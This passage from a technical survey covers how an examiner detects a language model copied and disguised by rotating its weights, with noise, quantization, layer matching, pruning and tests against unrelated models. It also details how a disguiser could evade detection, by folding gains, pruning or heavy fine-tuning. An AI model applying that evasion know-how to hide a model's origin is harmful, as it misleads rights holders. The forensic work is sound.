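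Bounds for the polar factor of a general matrix, like the one in *Perturbation bounds on the polar decomposition*, also divide by the sum of the two smallest singular values. Söderkvist shows that applying them to M gives a much looser result when the largest singular value of E far exceeds the smallest. The result is looser because these bounds allow for any error in M, while the actual error, EᵀN, is small in the directions where E has small singular values.

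When the rows are paired, the error in the polar factor depends on the sums of pairs of singular values of M, and the gaps between them don't matter. If two singular values are close, noise turns the matching columns of U and V together, and the turn cancels in UVᵀ. *Gauge-invariant representation holonomy* (2026) instead bounds the change in the polar factor by twice the size of the error in M divided by the smallest gap between neighbouring singular values. With 4,096 singular values, some are almost certain to be nearly equal, so this bound can make the rotation look much more uncertain than it is. Without paired rows, the examiner has to match principal axes, and then the gaps matter too.

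Weak directions are a real difficulty, not just an artifact of the proofs. *Perturbation Bounds for Procrustes, Classical Scaling, and Trilateration* (2018) bounds the misfit that remains between two sets of points after the best alignment, and the inverse of the smallest singular value appears in both the upper and lower bounds.

The first-order formula becomes unreliable for a group of k weak axes when their shared singular value a is not well above s√k. It predicts a combined squared error of about k²s²/(2a²), which grows without limit as a shrinks. The true error levels off at about 2k, the average squared distance between two random k-by-k orthogonal matrices. With 10 percent noise, d = 4,096 and 128,256 rows, s√k for a group of 1,000 axes is about 1 percent of the average singular value.

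### A test on two real embedding tables

Zhang and Goldstein added Gaussian noise to the embedding tables of Qwen3-0.6B-Base (d = 1,024) and Llama-3.2-3B (d = 3,072), then ran MDIR on the original and noisy tables. They did not rotate the tables, so the right answer was the identity and the largest possible trace was d. They also measured similarity with the cosine between the original and noisy weights and with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the pattern of inner products in two sets of vectors and does not change under rotation. To see how the noise affected the models, they measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25 percent.

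| Model | Noise (s/t) | Trace | Cosine | CKA | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0 | 1,024 | 1 | 1 | 50.4 |
| | 0.1 | 1,023.98 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 49.7 |
| | 0.3 | 1,023.82 | 0.958 | 0.973 | 40.0 |
| | 1.0 | 1,021.96 | 0.707 | 0.582 | 27.1 |
| | 3.0 | 1,005.6 | 0.316 | 0.291 | 25.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0 | 3,072 | 1 | 1 | 54.1 |
| | 0.1 | 3,071.77 | 0.995 | 0.9986 | 53.7 |
| | 0.3 | 3,069.88 | 0.958 | 0.985 | 51.3 |
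| | 1.0 | 3,048.44 | 0.707 | 0.721 | 26.0 |
| | 3.0 | 2,859.64 | 0.316 | 0.455 | 24.9 |

When the noise is as large as the embeddings, both models perform close to chance, but the normalized trace is still above 0.99. A developer therefore can't hide a rotation by adding noise without ruining the model's performance. Noise of 0.1 lowers Llama's MMLU score by only 0.4 points, but it moves a rotated vector by just 1.2 percent.

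If Zhang and Goldstein had also applied a secret rotation, the cosine would have been about zero at every noise level, even with no noise. But the trace between the estimate and the true rotation would have been the same as in the table, because Gaussian noise has no preferred direction.

The experiment also tests the error formula. For orthogonal matrices, ‖Q̂ − Q‖² = 2d − 2 tr(Q̂ᵀQ), so the trace falls short of d by half the squared error. With equal singular values, the predicted shortfall is d(d−1)s²/(4nt²). Zhang and Goldstein do not make this prediction. The predicted values below come from this formula, where the number of rows n is 128,256 for Llama and 151,936 for Qwen.

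| Noise (s/t) | Llama: predicted loss | Llama: measured loss | Qwen: predicted loss | Qwen: measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.017 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 1.66 | 2.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 1.0 | 18.4 | 23.6 | 1.72 | 2.04 |
| 3.0 | 165.5 | 212.4 | 15.5 | 18.4 |

The loss grows with the square of the noise, as predicted. Tripling the noise from 1.0 to 3.0 multiplies the loss by 9.01 for Llama and 9.02 for Qwen. The first-order formula still works when the noise is three times as large as the embeddings because, for equal singular values and large d, the next term in the expansion of the trace, which would grow with the fourth power of the noise, is zero.

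The measured loss is about 28 percent larger than predicted for Llama and 18 percent larger for Qwen. Uneven singular values are the likely reason, since they can only increase the first-order error, and they do so by the same factor at every noise level. A table in which half the singular values are twice as large as the other half would lose 28 percent more trace than one with equal singular values. Other uneven patterns would have the same effect, and computing the singular values of Llama's table would show whether they explain the whole gap.

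An examiner doesn't know s in advance but can estimate it from the fit. The fit has d(d−1)/2 free parameters, which absorb a small part of the noise, so

s² ≈ ‖E' − EQ̂‖² / (nd − d(d−1)/2).

Putting this s and the singular values of E into the error formula gives an error bar for Q̂. The examiner can check it by comparing estimates from two random halves of the tokens, as with the probe text. Each half-estimate has twice the squared error of the full estimate, and the two errors are independent, so the error of the full estimate should be about half the distance between the half-estimates.

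### Rounding and quantization

Quantization stores each weight as one of a small number of levels, such as 16 for 4 bits. If neighbouring levels are a step Δ apart, rounding to the nearest one gives an error between −Δ/2 and Δ/2. If the errors are spread evenly over that interval, their standard deviation is Δ/√12. Rounding is deterministic, but as long as the step is smaller than the typical spread of the weights, the errors are almost uncorrelated with the weights and behave like independent noise.

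Suppose the quantization levels cover the range from −4t to 4t, where t is the standard deviation of the entries. A general rotation mixes thousands of coordinates into each entry, so the entries roughly follow a bell curve, and only about 6 in 100,000 fall outside this range. With 8 bits, the step is 8t/256 = 0.031t and the rounding noise is 0.9 percent of t. With 4 bits, the step is 0.5t and the noise is 14 percent of t.

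Many released models use bfloat16, which keeps eight significant binary digits. The spacing between the values it can represent grows with the size of the number, and its rounding error is about 0.15 percent of t. At d = 4,096 with 128,256 rows and equal singular values, the formula gives the following errors.

| Storage | Noise (s/t) | Error in a rotated vector |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 0.15% | 0.02% |
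| 8 bits | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 6 bits | 3.6% | 0.5% |
| 5 bits | 7.2% | 0.9% |
| 4 bits | 14% | 1.8% |

A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens doubles the errors in the last column. Formats that give each small block of weights its own scale do somewhat better, because the step adapts to the weights in the block. At 2 bits, the step would be 2t, which is too coarse for the independence assumption to hold.

Many quantized models keep their embeddings at higher precision than the rest of the weights. Hugging Face's *Quantization* page lists AWQ, GPTQ and bitsandbytes as methods that its Transformers library supports. These normally convert the linear layers and leave the embedding table in 16 bits, so the examiner can treat such a model as unquantized. In AMD's *Model quantization techniques*, a sample configuration for an 8-bit floating-point format leaves the unembedding layer, lm_head, unquantized.

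llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, does quantize embeddings. According to Qwen's *llama.cpp* documentation, a single file can store the embeddings in a different format from the other weights. Debian's manual for the quantizing tool lists separate options for the embedding table and the output matrix. By default, the code in *llama quant* stores the output matrix at about 6 bits in most cases, 5 bits in the most compressed files and 8 bits in some others. Models with tied embeddings use the same setting for their single table. When the tables are separate, the embedding table usually gets the file's ordinary format, which is often 4 bits. Even at 4 bits, the examiner recovers the rotation to within about 2 percent.

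If the disguiser started from the published bfloat16 file, the rounding already in that file does not count as noise, because both models inherit it. If both tables have independent errors, the variances of those errors add.

### Why further training differs from noise

Zhang and Goldstein's equation for the suspect's table has a single error term for both added noise and further training. Noise averages out over the vocabulary, but training changes many rows in related ways, so its effect on the estimate doesn't average out in the same way.

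For example, suppose training applies the same small linear change to every row before the rotation, so that E' = E(I + B)Q. In E's principal axes, the estimate is then off by

K_ij = (aᵢ²B_ij − aⱼ²B_ji) / (aᵢ² + aⱼ²).

The number of rows no longer appears in the formula, so a larger vocabulary doesn't help. If B_ji = −B_ij, the change is a small rotation, and the estimate includes all of it. If B_ij = B_ji, the change is a stretch, and the estimate includes a fraction of it that depends on how different aᵢ and aⱼ are.

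Zhang and Goldstein expect little drift of this kind because rotating the whole model changes neither its outputs nor its training loss. The gradient therefore has no component along such a rotation. They conclude that training leaves the model's orientation unchanged, provided that the arithmetic is exact and the optimizer treats all directions alike. Plain gradient descent, its momentum variants and Muon meet the second condition, but AdamW, the most common optimizer for language models, does not because it rescales each coordinate separately. Zhang and Goldstein argue that AdamW probably still follows the gradient closely enough to keep the drift small, and they point to good results on models trained with it for trillions of additional tokens.

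Even for gradient descent, the argument applies only to the model as a whole, whereas the examiner's estimate uses only the embedding table. If G_W is the gradient for a matrix W, rotational symmetry requires the sum of WᵀG_W over all the matrices that read from or write to the residual stream to be symmetric. The embedding table's own term need not be symmetric, so the embeddings can turn slightly one way while the layers turn the other way.

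Steps can also add up to a net rotation even when no single step has a rotational part. Learned gains do not commute with a rotation, so they break the rotational symmetry from the start.

### How far embeddings move

Zhang and Goldstein's p-values give a rough measure of the drift. Their bound on the p-value is d! · exp(−c²/2), where c is the trace, so we can solve for c. Alibaba's Qwen team built Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B from the weights of the smaller Qwen1.5-1.8B, then trained it further. Both models have d = 2,048, and the pair's p-value of 10⁻³⁶¹⁰⁴⁹ corresponds to a trace of about 1,300, or a normalized trace of 0.63. The same calculation reproduces the p-values in their tokenizer experiment.

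Zhang and Goldstein mention a trace of 0.4d as typical for related models. They use it to explain why their p-values are so small and don't present it as an average over measured pairs. It is close to the 0.36 from their tokenizer experiment.

Independent noise can't plausibly explain such values. With 151,936 rows and d = 2,048, the formula would require noise about ten times as large as the embeddings to bring the normalized trace down to 0.63. Noise that large would have made the model useless, so most of the change must be systematic.

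At a normalized trace of 0.63, the polar factor sends a random vector about 51 degrees away from the right direction, and at a trace of 0.4, about 66 degrees. The examiner can round such an estimate to a permutation but can't use it to undo a secret general rotation, as was also true after the change of tokenizer.

A second experiment by Zhang and Goldstein suggests that the original orientation survives a lot of training. They trained models of 291 million weights from scratch, some on 12 billion tokens of general web text and others on 4.6 billion tokens of mathematical text. Models that started from the same random weights still had clearly aligned embeddings after training on different datasets. The models were small, and the paper shows this result only as plots.

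Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AWM*, tested much longer continued training. Their method matches the columns of the two models' embedding tables by cosine similarity, allowing for reordering and sign flips, and then compares each layer's query and key matrices with a version of CKA. It correctly classified all 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs of models, including related models that had trained on up to 5.5 trillion further tokens. The coordinates of the stream therefore remain recognizable after a great deal of training, but these results do not measure how far the embeddings moved.

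Zeng and colleagues' method would also miss a general rotation. They argue that RMSNorm limits a disguiser to little more than scaling, reordering and sign flips, but this holds only if the gains stay where they are. A disguiser who first folds the gains into the weights can use any rotation. The columns of the two embedding tables would then no longer match, and the method needs that match to compare the layers.

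### Finding the rows that training left alone

Ordinary fine-tuning usually changes the embeddings much less than continued pretraining on trillions of tokens does. Many developers fine-tune with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to some layers and normally leaves the embedding table unchanged. The table is then an exact rotated copy of the original, up to rounding.

Even when a developer trains the whole model, some rows may hardly change. In a model with separate embedding and unembedding tables, a token's embedding gets a gradient only when the token appears in the training text. If the developer trains on English conversations, the rows for Thai or Georgian characters mostly stay put. AdamW's weight decay shrinks them a little, but it shrinks all their coordinates in proportion, so their directions don't change. (In a tied model, every row also serves as an unembedding row and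 receives a gradient at every step.)

The examiner doesn't know which tokens the developer used, but the fit can show it:

1. Fit Q on all the rows, each scaled to length 1.
2. Compute each row's misfit, the distance between its rotated version and the suspect's row.
3. Fit again using only the rows with the smallest misfits, as long as they span all d dimensions.
4. Repeat until the selection stops changing.

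Suppose training moved nine tenths of 128,256 rows by 10 percent each, in unrelated directions. The first fit would be off by a little over 1 percent, so the unmoved rows would have misfits of about 1 percent and the others about 10 percent. Fitting only the unmoved rows would then recover Q to within rounding error, since there are about 12,800 of them, about three times the 4,096 needed. If training moved rows in related ways, the first fit would be worse and the gap between the two groups less clear. The examiner should keep some of the selected tokens out of every fit and test on those, because a row chosen for its small misfit is a poor test of the fit.

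The table of misfits, E' − EQ̂, also shows whether the formula's error bar is reliable. For independent noise with n = 128,256 rows and d = 4,096, nearly all its singular values lie between s(√n − √d) and s(√n + √d), or 294s and 422s. Training typically makes a few singular values much larger, because it moves many tokens in the same directions, and leaves rows whose misfits differ widely in length. If the examiner sees this pattern, the actual error may be much larger than the error bar. The half-and-half check won't reveal the problem, since both halves of the vocabulary contain the same drift and the two estimates can agree while both are wrong.

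## Undoing the rotation in the layers and matching heads and neurons

In a model like Llama-3.1-8B, the embedding and unembedding tables hold only about an eighth of the weights, and the rest are in the layers. Once the examiner has an estimate Q̂ of the rotation, they can rotate the layers back and compare them with those of the source model.

1. Fold the gains in both models, and convert LayerNorm models to RMSNorm form.
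2. Multiply every matrix of the suspect that reads from or writes to the residual stream by Q̂ᵀ on the right.
3. If the models have different numbers of layers, work out which layers correspond.
4. In each layer, put the suspect's MLP neurons and attention heads in the source's order, and undo any changes inside the heads.
5. For each matrix, divide the squared difference that remains by the squared size of the source's matrix.

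Step 2 multiplies a folded reading matrix W' = WQ by Q̂ᵀ, giving WQQ̂ᵀ, which equals W if the estimate Q̂ is right. An error in Q̂ shows up only when the result is compared with the source's weights. Running the unrotated suspect doesn't reveal the error, because any orthogonal matrix leaves the outputs unchanged if the examiner applies it everywhere.

Step 4 is necessary because a disguiser can rearrange the numbers each layer computes between reading from the stream and writing to it, without changing what the layer writes. Q doesn't act on these internal numbers, so undoing Q doesn't undo the rearrangement.

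### Reordered neurons

An MLP neuron has one row in each of the gate, up and down matrices. The MLP sums its neurons' contributions, so their order doesn't matter. Suppose a two-neuron layer in the two-dimensional example has gate rows (3, 1) and (1, −2). The disguiser applies Q and swaps the neurons, so the suspect's gate rows are (2.2, −0.4) and (1, 3). Multiplying by Qᵀ gives (1, −2) and (3, 1), which are the original rows in swapped order.

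A disguiser can also rescale neurons one by one. In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) list the changes that don't affect a transformer's outputs, so they can line up separately trained models before averaging their weights. In a gated MLP, each neuron can have its own constant c, which multiplies its weights in the up matrix and divides its weights in the down matrix. The gate row can't be rescaled this way in models like Llama, because it feeds a nonlinear activation function.

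The gate rows are therefore the best ones to match. The examiner computes the cosine between every unrotated gate row and every gate row of the source. In an exact copy, a row has cosine 1 with its partner and usually a cosine near zero with the others. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons per layer, so this takes about 0.8 trillion multiplications per layer, fewer than forming M from the embeddings. The examiner then compares the up rows of matched neurons to get each neuron's scale factor, and the down rows should be scaled by its inverse.

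An examiner can also match neurons without Q, because the rotation cancels before the stream reaches them, so a neuron has the same activations in both models on the same text. Zhu and colleagues use this in a second test that is robust to rotations. They match neurons once by their gate activations and once by their up activations, then check whether the two matchings agree. Once the neurons are matched, an examiner can treat the gate rows as paired rows and estimate Q from them, even if the embedding table is unusable.

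### Reordered and altered attention heads

The attention part adds up the outputs of its heads, so their order is free too. Each head has four matrices, which we can call W_q, W_k, W_v and W_o, for queries, keys, values and output. Each has one row of d numbers per internal coordinate of the head, 128 rows in Llama-3.1-8B. If position encoding doesn't interfere, any invertible matrices A and H give an equivalent head:

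W_q → A W_q, W_k → (A⁻¹)ᵀ W_k, W_v → H W_v, W_o → (H⁻¹)ᵀ W_o.

A and H cancel in the products W_qᵀW_k and W_vᵀW_o. These d-by-d products are the head's QK circuit, which determines which tokens the head attends to, and its OV circuit, which determines what it copies from them. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* and Li and Shen both match heads by these circuits. For every pair of heads, they add the squared distance between the QK circuits to the squared distance between the OV circuits, then use linear assignment to find the pairing with the smallest total.

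It isn't necessary to write out the d-by-d matrices. If W̃ is a suspect matrix after step 2, the inner product of the two QK circuits is

tr((W_q W̃_qᵀ)(W̃_k W_kᵀ)),

which needs only 128-by-128 matrices. The same trick gives the size of each circuit and the distances between OV circuits.

Many models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 query heads in eight groups of four. Query heads can trade places within a group, and whole groups can trade places, but a query head can't move to another group.

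Rotary position encoding (RoPE) restricts A severely. It divides the coordinates of queries and keys into pairs and turns each pair by an angle that grows with the token's position, at a different speed for each pair. A has to commute with all these turns, so it can only turn each pair by a fixed angle and rescale it. That leaves 64 angles and 64 scales for a set of keys with 128 coordinates. If p₁, p₂ are the unrotated query rows for a pair and q₁, q₂ are the source's, the best fit of the form p₁ = aq₁ + bq₂, p₂ = −bq₁ + aq₂ has

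a = (p₁·q₁ + p₂·q₂)/(‖q₁‖² + ‖q₂‖²), b = (p₁·q₂ − p₂·q₁)/(‖q₁‖² + ‖q₂‖²).

The keys should show the same angle and the inverse scale, which provides a held-out test. File formats differ in which coordinates form a pair, so the usual conversion of Meta's original Llama files reorders the query and key rows. The examiner should first convert both models to the same format.

Some models also normalize queries and keys before comparing them (QK-norm). To accommodate both QK-norm and RoPE, Zhang and Goldstein restrict A to sign flips. Under RoPE, the two coordinates of a pair must flip together, a condition they don't state. Flipping only one would reverse the direction in which RoPE rotates the pair.

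### How MDIR solves for the inner changes

MDIR handles the layers much as it handles the embeddings. For the query matrix of a whole layer, with all heads stacked, it finds the orthogonal matrix R that brings RW_q closest to W̃_q. R is the polar factor of W̃_qW_qᵀ. Linear assignment then finds the nearest permutation, and the ratio of the two matrices' magnitudes gives the overall scale. MDIR treats the key matrix the same way.

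For the MLP, Zhang and Goldstein compute a polar factor for each of the gate, up and down matrices, add the three, and find the permutation closest to the sum. They suggest using only the up matrix if there isn't much noise, because the polar factors have 14,000 to 20,000 rows.

The polar factor in the MLP fit isn't unique for Llama-3.1-8B, a weakness that they don't discuss. The product of the two up matrices is 14,336 by 14,336 but has rank at most 4,096, which leaves part of the polar factor undetermined. If that part is set to zero, the correct entries for an exact copy average 0.29, while the others are typically about 0.004, so the permutation is still easy to identify. Comparing gate rows directly finds the same permutation with less computation, and rescaling neurons doesn't affect the result.

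Zhang and Goldstein say that their method is not guaranteed to recover the change to values and outputs, because H can be any invertible matrix and the fit allows only orthogonal ones. They leave the general case to future work. The version of the algorithm they use in practice doesn't match heads separately. They say it recognizes scaling combined with reordering but might miss other combinations of changes.

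Once the heads are matched, however, the general case is an ordinary regression:

H = W̃_vW_vᵀ(W_vW_vᵀ)⁻¹.

With 128 coordinates per head and d = 4,096, H has 16,384 unknowns and the value matrix supplies 524,288 equations. The output matrix provides a check, since it should have changed by (H⁻¹)ᵀ. Li and Shen also note that the remaining changes inside each head have closed-form solutions. The order of the steps matters because, if every head has its own values and the examiner fits a single H for the whole layer, H has as many unknowns as equations and the regression will fit any two models perfectly.

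### Models with more or fewer layers

A developer can build a deeper model by repeating layers or a shallower one by removing them. To find which layers correspond, Zhang and Goldstein run the fit on the value matrices of every pair of layers and put the results in a table.

They tested this on SOLAR-10.7B, a 48-layer model built from the 32 layers of Mistral-7B-v0.1. In the table, SOLAR's first 24 layers match Mistral's first 24, and its last 24 match Mistral's last 24, as SOLAR's technical report describes. Mistral's layers 9 to 24 therefore appear twice. Zhang and Goldstein propose reading such a table by solving an ordered matching problem. If that means pairing layers one to one in order, it would explain at most 32 of SOLAR's 48 layers. Matching each suspect layer to its best source layer avoids this limit.

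Meta pruned Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, from Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32. MDIR traces the smaller model's layers to layers 0 to 5, 8, 11, 14, 17, 20, 23, 26, 29, 30 and 31 of the larger model, counting from zero. These are the first six layers, the last three, and every third layer in between. Zhu and colleagues report that their activation test, run on every pair of blocks, also identified the source layers of Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B.

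REEF, an earlier method that compares activations with CKA, gave blurry tables for both pairs of models. It also found similarities above 0.9 between some layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B-Base, two models with no known connection. Neighbouring layers have similar activations but quite different weights, so weights are better for matching layers.

### What happens to Q when the width changes

Pruning can also remove coordinates from the residual stream. If the suspect keeps d' of the source's d coordinates and then rotates them, E' = ET, where T is a d × d' matrix whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1. So TᵀT = I, but TTᵀ is not the identity, because T discards the removed coordinates.

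The polar factor of EᵀE' is then generally not T. The derivation for equal widths assumed that ‖EΩ‖² is the same for every candidate Ω, which is false when Ω discards some directions. Suppose pruning keeps only the first coordinate of the two-dimensional example. The suspect's table is the column (1, 0, 1), and EᵀE' is the column (2, 1). Its polar factor is (2, 1)/√5 = (0.89, 0.45), which is 27 degrees away from the correct (1, 0). The estimate tilts towards the removed coordinate because the two coordinates are correlated across tokens.

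Ordinary regression gives the correct answer here, (EᵀE)⁻¹EᵀE' = (1, 0), and it returns T exactly if E has full column rank and nothing else has changed. With noise, regression becomes unreliable in the weak directions, so it makes sense to compute both the regression and Procrustes solutions and keep the one that better maps held-out tokens.

For Llama-3.2-1B, the slanted lines that Zhang and Goldstein saw in the polar factor of the embeddings also appear in the fits inside the attention layers, so pruning kept about half of the heads' internal coordinates as well. They report a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁹¹⁸ for this pair, which corresponds by their formula to a normalized trace of 0.12 to 0.15, depending on which model's width one uses. If a secret rotation were applied on top of this pruning, the examiner's first estimate would be very poor.

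A disguiser can also make a model wider. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* shows that a rectangular matrix with perpendicular unit rows can map a model into a wider stream without changing its outputs. RMSNorm then divides by a smaller number, so the disguiser has to rescale the reading matrices to compensate. The polar factor recovers this kind of matrix exactly, because widening discards nothing. The widened model would also look suspicious, since a table with 5,120 columns would have a rank of only 4,096.

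### Improving the estimate with the layers

After step 2, the suspect's matrix differs from the source's by W(QQ̂ᵀ − I), plus whatever the developer changed. The factor QQ̂ᵀ − I is the same in every layer, so a 1.3 percent error in the rotation becomes an error of about 1.3 percent in all the weights. If one small extra rotation reduces the misfit in all layers at once, the estimate was off, whereas differences that vary from layer to layer come from real changes to the model.

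To correct the estimate, the examiner adds up the products for all the stream-facing matrices,

M = EᵀE' + HᵀH' + ΣWᵀW',

and takes the polar factor again. H and H' are the folded unembeddings, as before, and W' is a suspect matrix after matching neurons and heads but before undoing Q. Li and Shen and *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* both estimate one rotation from the pooled weights in this way.

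The layers of Llama-3.1-8B have about 1.7 million rows of 4,096 numbers. Together with the two tables, that is 15 times as many rows as the embedding table alone. If every row has the same length and independent noise of the same size, using all of them reduces the error in Q̂ from 1.3 to about 0.3 percent.

Li and Shen fit the pooled weights first, then match heads and neurons, and recommend repeating the steps because each affects the others. An examiner should start with the embeddings alone, if they are usable, because the MLP rows are mispaired and only add noise until the neurons are matched. The earlier paper *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations* (2024) considers a similar choice for permutations, between pooling features from all layers and estimating a separate permutation for each layer.

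Pooling also helps with the drift that further training causes. One step of plain gradient descent replaces each W with W − ηG_W, where η is the step size. For an unrotated copy, the pooled M is then

M = ΣWᵀW − ηΣWᵀG_W.

As noted earlier, rotational symmetry makes the second sum symmetric. M is therefore symmetric and, for a small step, positive definite, so its polar factor is exactly the identity. Such a step can rotate the embedding table slightly without changing the pooled estimate. This holds only if the sum includes every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream, without reweighting, so the rescaling that best reduces noise weakens the protection against drift. Over many steps, or with AdamW, the cancellation is only approximate.

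The layers could even be used to correct a bad first estimate of Q. In Zhang and Goldstein's experiment, the embeddings gave a normalized trace of only 0.36 after the tokenizer changed. If a gate row's weights have barely changed, rotating it back with such an estimate should still give it a cosine of about 0.36 with its partner. Among 4,864 neurons at d = 896, the largest cosine with an unrelated random row would be about 0.14. So the examiner could match most of the neurons, refit Q from their rows, and repeat. The margin would be smaller in practice, because real neurons have more in common than random vectors. Nobody seems to have tried this on a disguised model.

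### When the suspect's embeddings are missing

*Privacy from Symmetry* covers a case in which the examiner has the suspect's layers but not its embedding table. The user uploads only the fine-tuned and rotated layers, and the server, which knows the public model they came from, tries to find the rotation. All blocks share the stream's rotation Q, but each block b also has a secret orthogonal matrix A_b, which acts inside its heads:

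W_q' = A_bW_qQ, W_k' = A_bW_kQ.

Here W_q and W_k are the stacked query and key matrices of the fine-tuned model. The server uses the public weights in their place. There is no closed-form solution for A_b and Q together, but each is a Procrustes problem if the other is known. The first attack alternates between them for a single block:

1. Start with A_b and Q both equal to the identity.
2. Set A_b to the polar factor of W_q'QᵀW_qᵀ + W_k'QᵀW_kᵀ.
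3. Set Q to the polar factor of W_qᵀA_bᵀW_q' + W_kᵀA_bᵀW_k'.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, 1,000 times in the experiments.

No step can increase the error, but the process can get stuck at a bad solution, and the identity is a poor starting point if Q is random.

The second attack uses a Gram matrix, the product of a block's key and query matrices, in which A_b cancels:

W_k'ᵀW_q' = Qᵀ(W_kᵀW_q)Q.

Every block gives one such equation for the same Q. The attack runs 2,500 steps of gradient descent over orthogonal matrices to minimize the total squared error across all blocks.

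The researchers tested both attacks on three sizes of GPT-2 and on Llama 3.2 1B, modified so that normalization uses a single gain. They fine-tuned each model on PubMed abstracts for five epochs, with a learning rate of 10⁻³ chosen to move the weights well away from the public ones. Each attack then estimated Q, rotated the user's embeddings back, and looked up the nearest tokens in the public embedding table. The scores below are the percentage of tokens whose correct match was among the 10 or 100 nearest, at the checkpoint with the lowest validation perplexity.

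| Model | No rotation, top 10 | Alternating, top 10 | Gram, top 10 | Alternating, top 100 | Gram, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 35.8 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 39.3 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 5.5 |
| GPT-2 Large | 38.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.8 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 2.0 |

As fine-tuning went on, alternating Procrustes collapsed quickly, while the Gram attack lasted longer before it too came close to random guessing. Picking 100 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens at random would include the right one 0.2 percent of the time, so the Gram attack's 5.5 percent on GPT-2 Medium is still above chance. But each random seed used only 128 tokens, so one token changes that seed's score by 0.8 percentage points.

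The scores understate how well the attacks recovered Q, because fine-tuning also moved the embeddings. Even with no rotation to undo, the lookup found at most 39 percent of tokens (first column). *Privacy from Symmetry* doesn't report how close the estimated rotations were to the true one.

Stronger attacks also seem possible. The server could solve for each block's A_b separately and then sum the products from all blocks when solving for Q, although the paper says that the alternating method can't combine blocks because each has its own A_b. For Llama, RoPE restricts A_b to one angle per coordinate pair, which the published algorithm doesn't exploit. Neither attack uses the MLP weights, where the uploaded matrices differ from the fine-tuned ones only by Q and a reordering of the neurons. The methods for a shuffled vocabulary therefore also apply to the gate matrices.

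The more worrying result for an examiner is that the models still worked after such heavy fine-tuning. Their perplexity on PubMed stayed within 1 percent of that of unmodified models given the same fine-tuning, whereas adding enough noise to hide a rotation would ruin a model. But a learning rate of 10⁻³ is high for fine-tuning, and gentler training and an examiner who also has the suspect's embeddings were not tested.

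## Deciding whether a good fit shows a common origin

Procrustes always returns a rotation, even when the two models are unrelated. Zhu and colleagues saw this when they tried to undo a rotation they had used to disguise a model. They looked for the rotation that brings a weight matrix of one model closest to the corresponding matrix of the other, and found that this also aligned independently trained models. The same happened when they used activations instead of weights. They concluded that undoing a rotation this way is unreliable.

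A rotation can fit two independent models well because it has millions of free parameters and overfits, or because the models really are similar. Testing the rotation on held-out data can expose overfitting. Independent models that really are similar will still pass this test, and only their layer weights can then be used to distinguish similarity from copying.

### How well a rotation fits two unrelated tables

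Take two tables X and Y, each with n rows of d independent Gaussian numbers. They have nothing in common. Treat each table as one long list of numbers and measure the fit by the cosine between XQ̂ and Y. The best rotation makes this cosine equal to

(s₁ + … + s_d) / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖),

where the sᵢ are the singular values of XᵀY. When n is much larger than d, the entries of XᵀY behave like independent Gaussian numbers with variance n. The singular values of such a matrix average 8/(3π) = 0.85 times √(nd), so they add up to 0.85 d√(nd). Dividing by ‖X‖‖Y‖, which is about nd, gives a cosine of 0.85√(d/n).

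The fit is much better with fewer rows. Random-matrix theory predicts a fit of 1 − n/(4d) for n rows when n is at most d. Zhu and colleagues report no figures for their fits, so the values below are predictions for Gaussian tables at d = 4,096, not measurements on models.

| Rows used in the fit | Cosine between two unrelated tables after the best rotation |
|---|---|
| 256 | 0.98 |
| 2,048 | 0.88 |
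| 4,096 | 0.75 |
| 8,192 | 0.57 |
| 32,768 | 0.30 |
| 128,256 | 0.15 |

A single weight matrix has too few rows for a good fit to show a common origin. In Llama-2-7B, a layer's query matrix has 4,096 rows of 4,096 numbers, so the best rotation between two unrelated query matrices would reach a cosine of 0.75 and cut the squared error by three quarters. For the up matrix, with 11,008 rows, the cosine would be 0.50. Someone who judged the fit by these numbers would see a relationship between any two models, as Zhu and colleagues did. If the suspect really is a copy, the estimated rotation is still correct, but the quality of the fit is not evidence of a common origin until the examiner has tested the rotation elsewhere.

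### Testing on rows that the fit has not used

The simplest remedy is to estimate Q̂ from four fifths of the tokens and compute the cosine on the rest. For unrelated Gaussian tables, this held-out cosine averages zero. Over 1,000 held-out rows at d = 4,096, its standard deviation is 1/√(1,000 × 4,096), about 0.0005, so even a weak real relationship is detectable.

It is safer to hold out whole groups of token variants than individual tokens. A vocabulary usually contains "the", " the", "The" and " The" as separate tokens with similar embeddings. If some of them are in the fit and others in the test, the overfitted part of the rotation carries over to the test rows.

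However, real models trained separately will not score zero. One reason is that embedding rows usually have a common component, and a fit on many rows maps one table's average row onto the other's. If that component accounts for 9 percent of the squared length in both tables, it alone gives a held-out cosine of about 0.09. Subtracting each table's average row removes this effect and does no harm if one table is a copy of the other.

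The other reason is that the two models learned from similar text. In both models, "Monday" is close to "Tuesday" and far from a closing bracket, and a rotation that matches such patterns on some tokens will match them on others too. Grave and colleagues aligned separately trained word embeddings, and their results show how strong this resemblance can be.

The examiner therefore needs to know how well unrelated models fit. They can run the whole procedure between the source model and several controls, which are models known to come from separate training runs, and compare the suspect's score with theirs. The controls should preferably have the same width as the source, share many tokens with it and have similar training data. A small set of controls can't give a very small p-value (the probability that an unrelated model would score at least as well as the suspect). With 19 controls, for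 example, the smallest possible p-value is 1/20. Controls are most useful when the suspect's score is far outside their range.

### Separately trained models can be near-rotations of each other

The activations of independent models can resemble each other very strongly. McCann tested the nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70m with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each activation vector as a sum of a few learned directions. An autoencoder trained on one copy reconstructed another copy's activations less accurately than predicting their average would.

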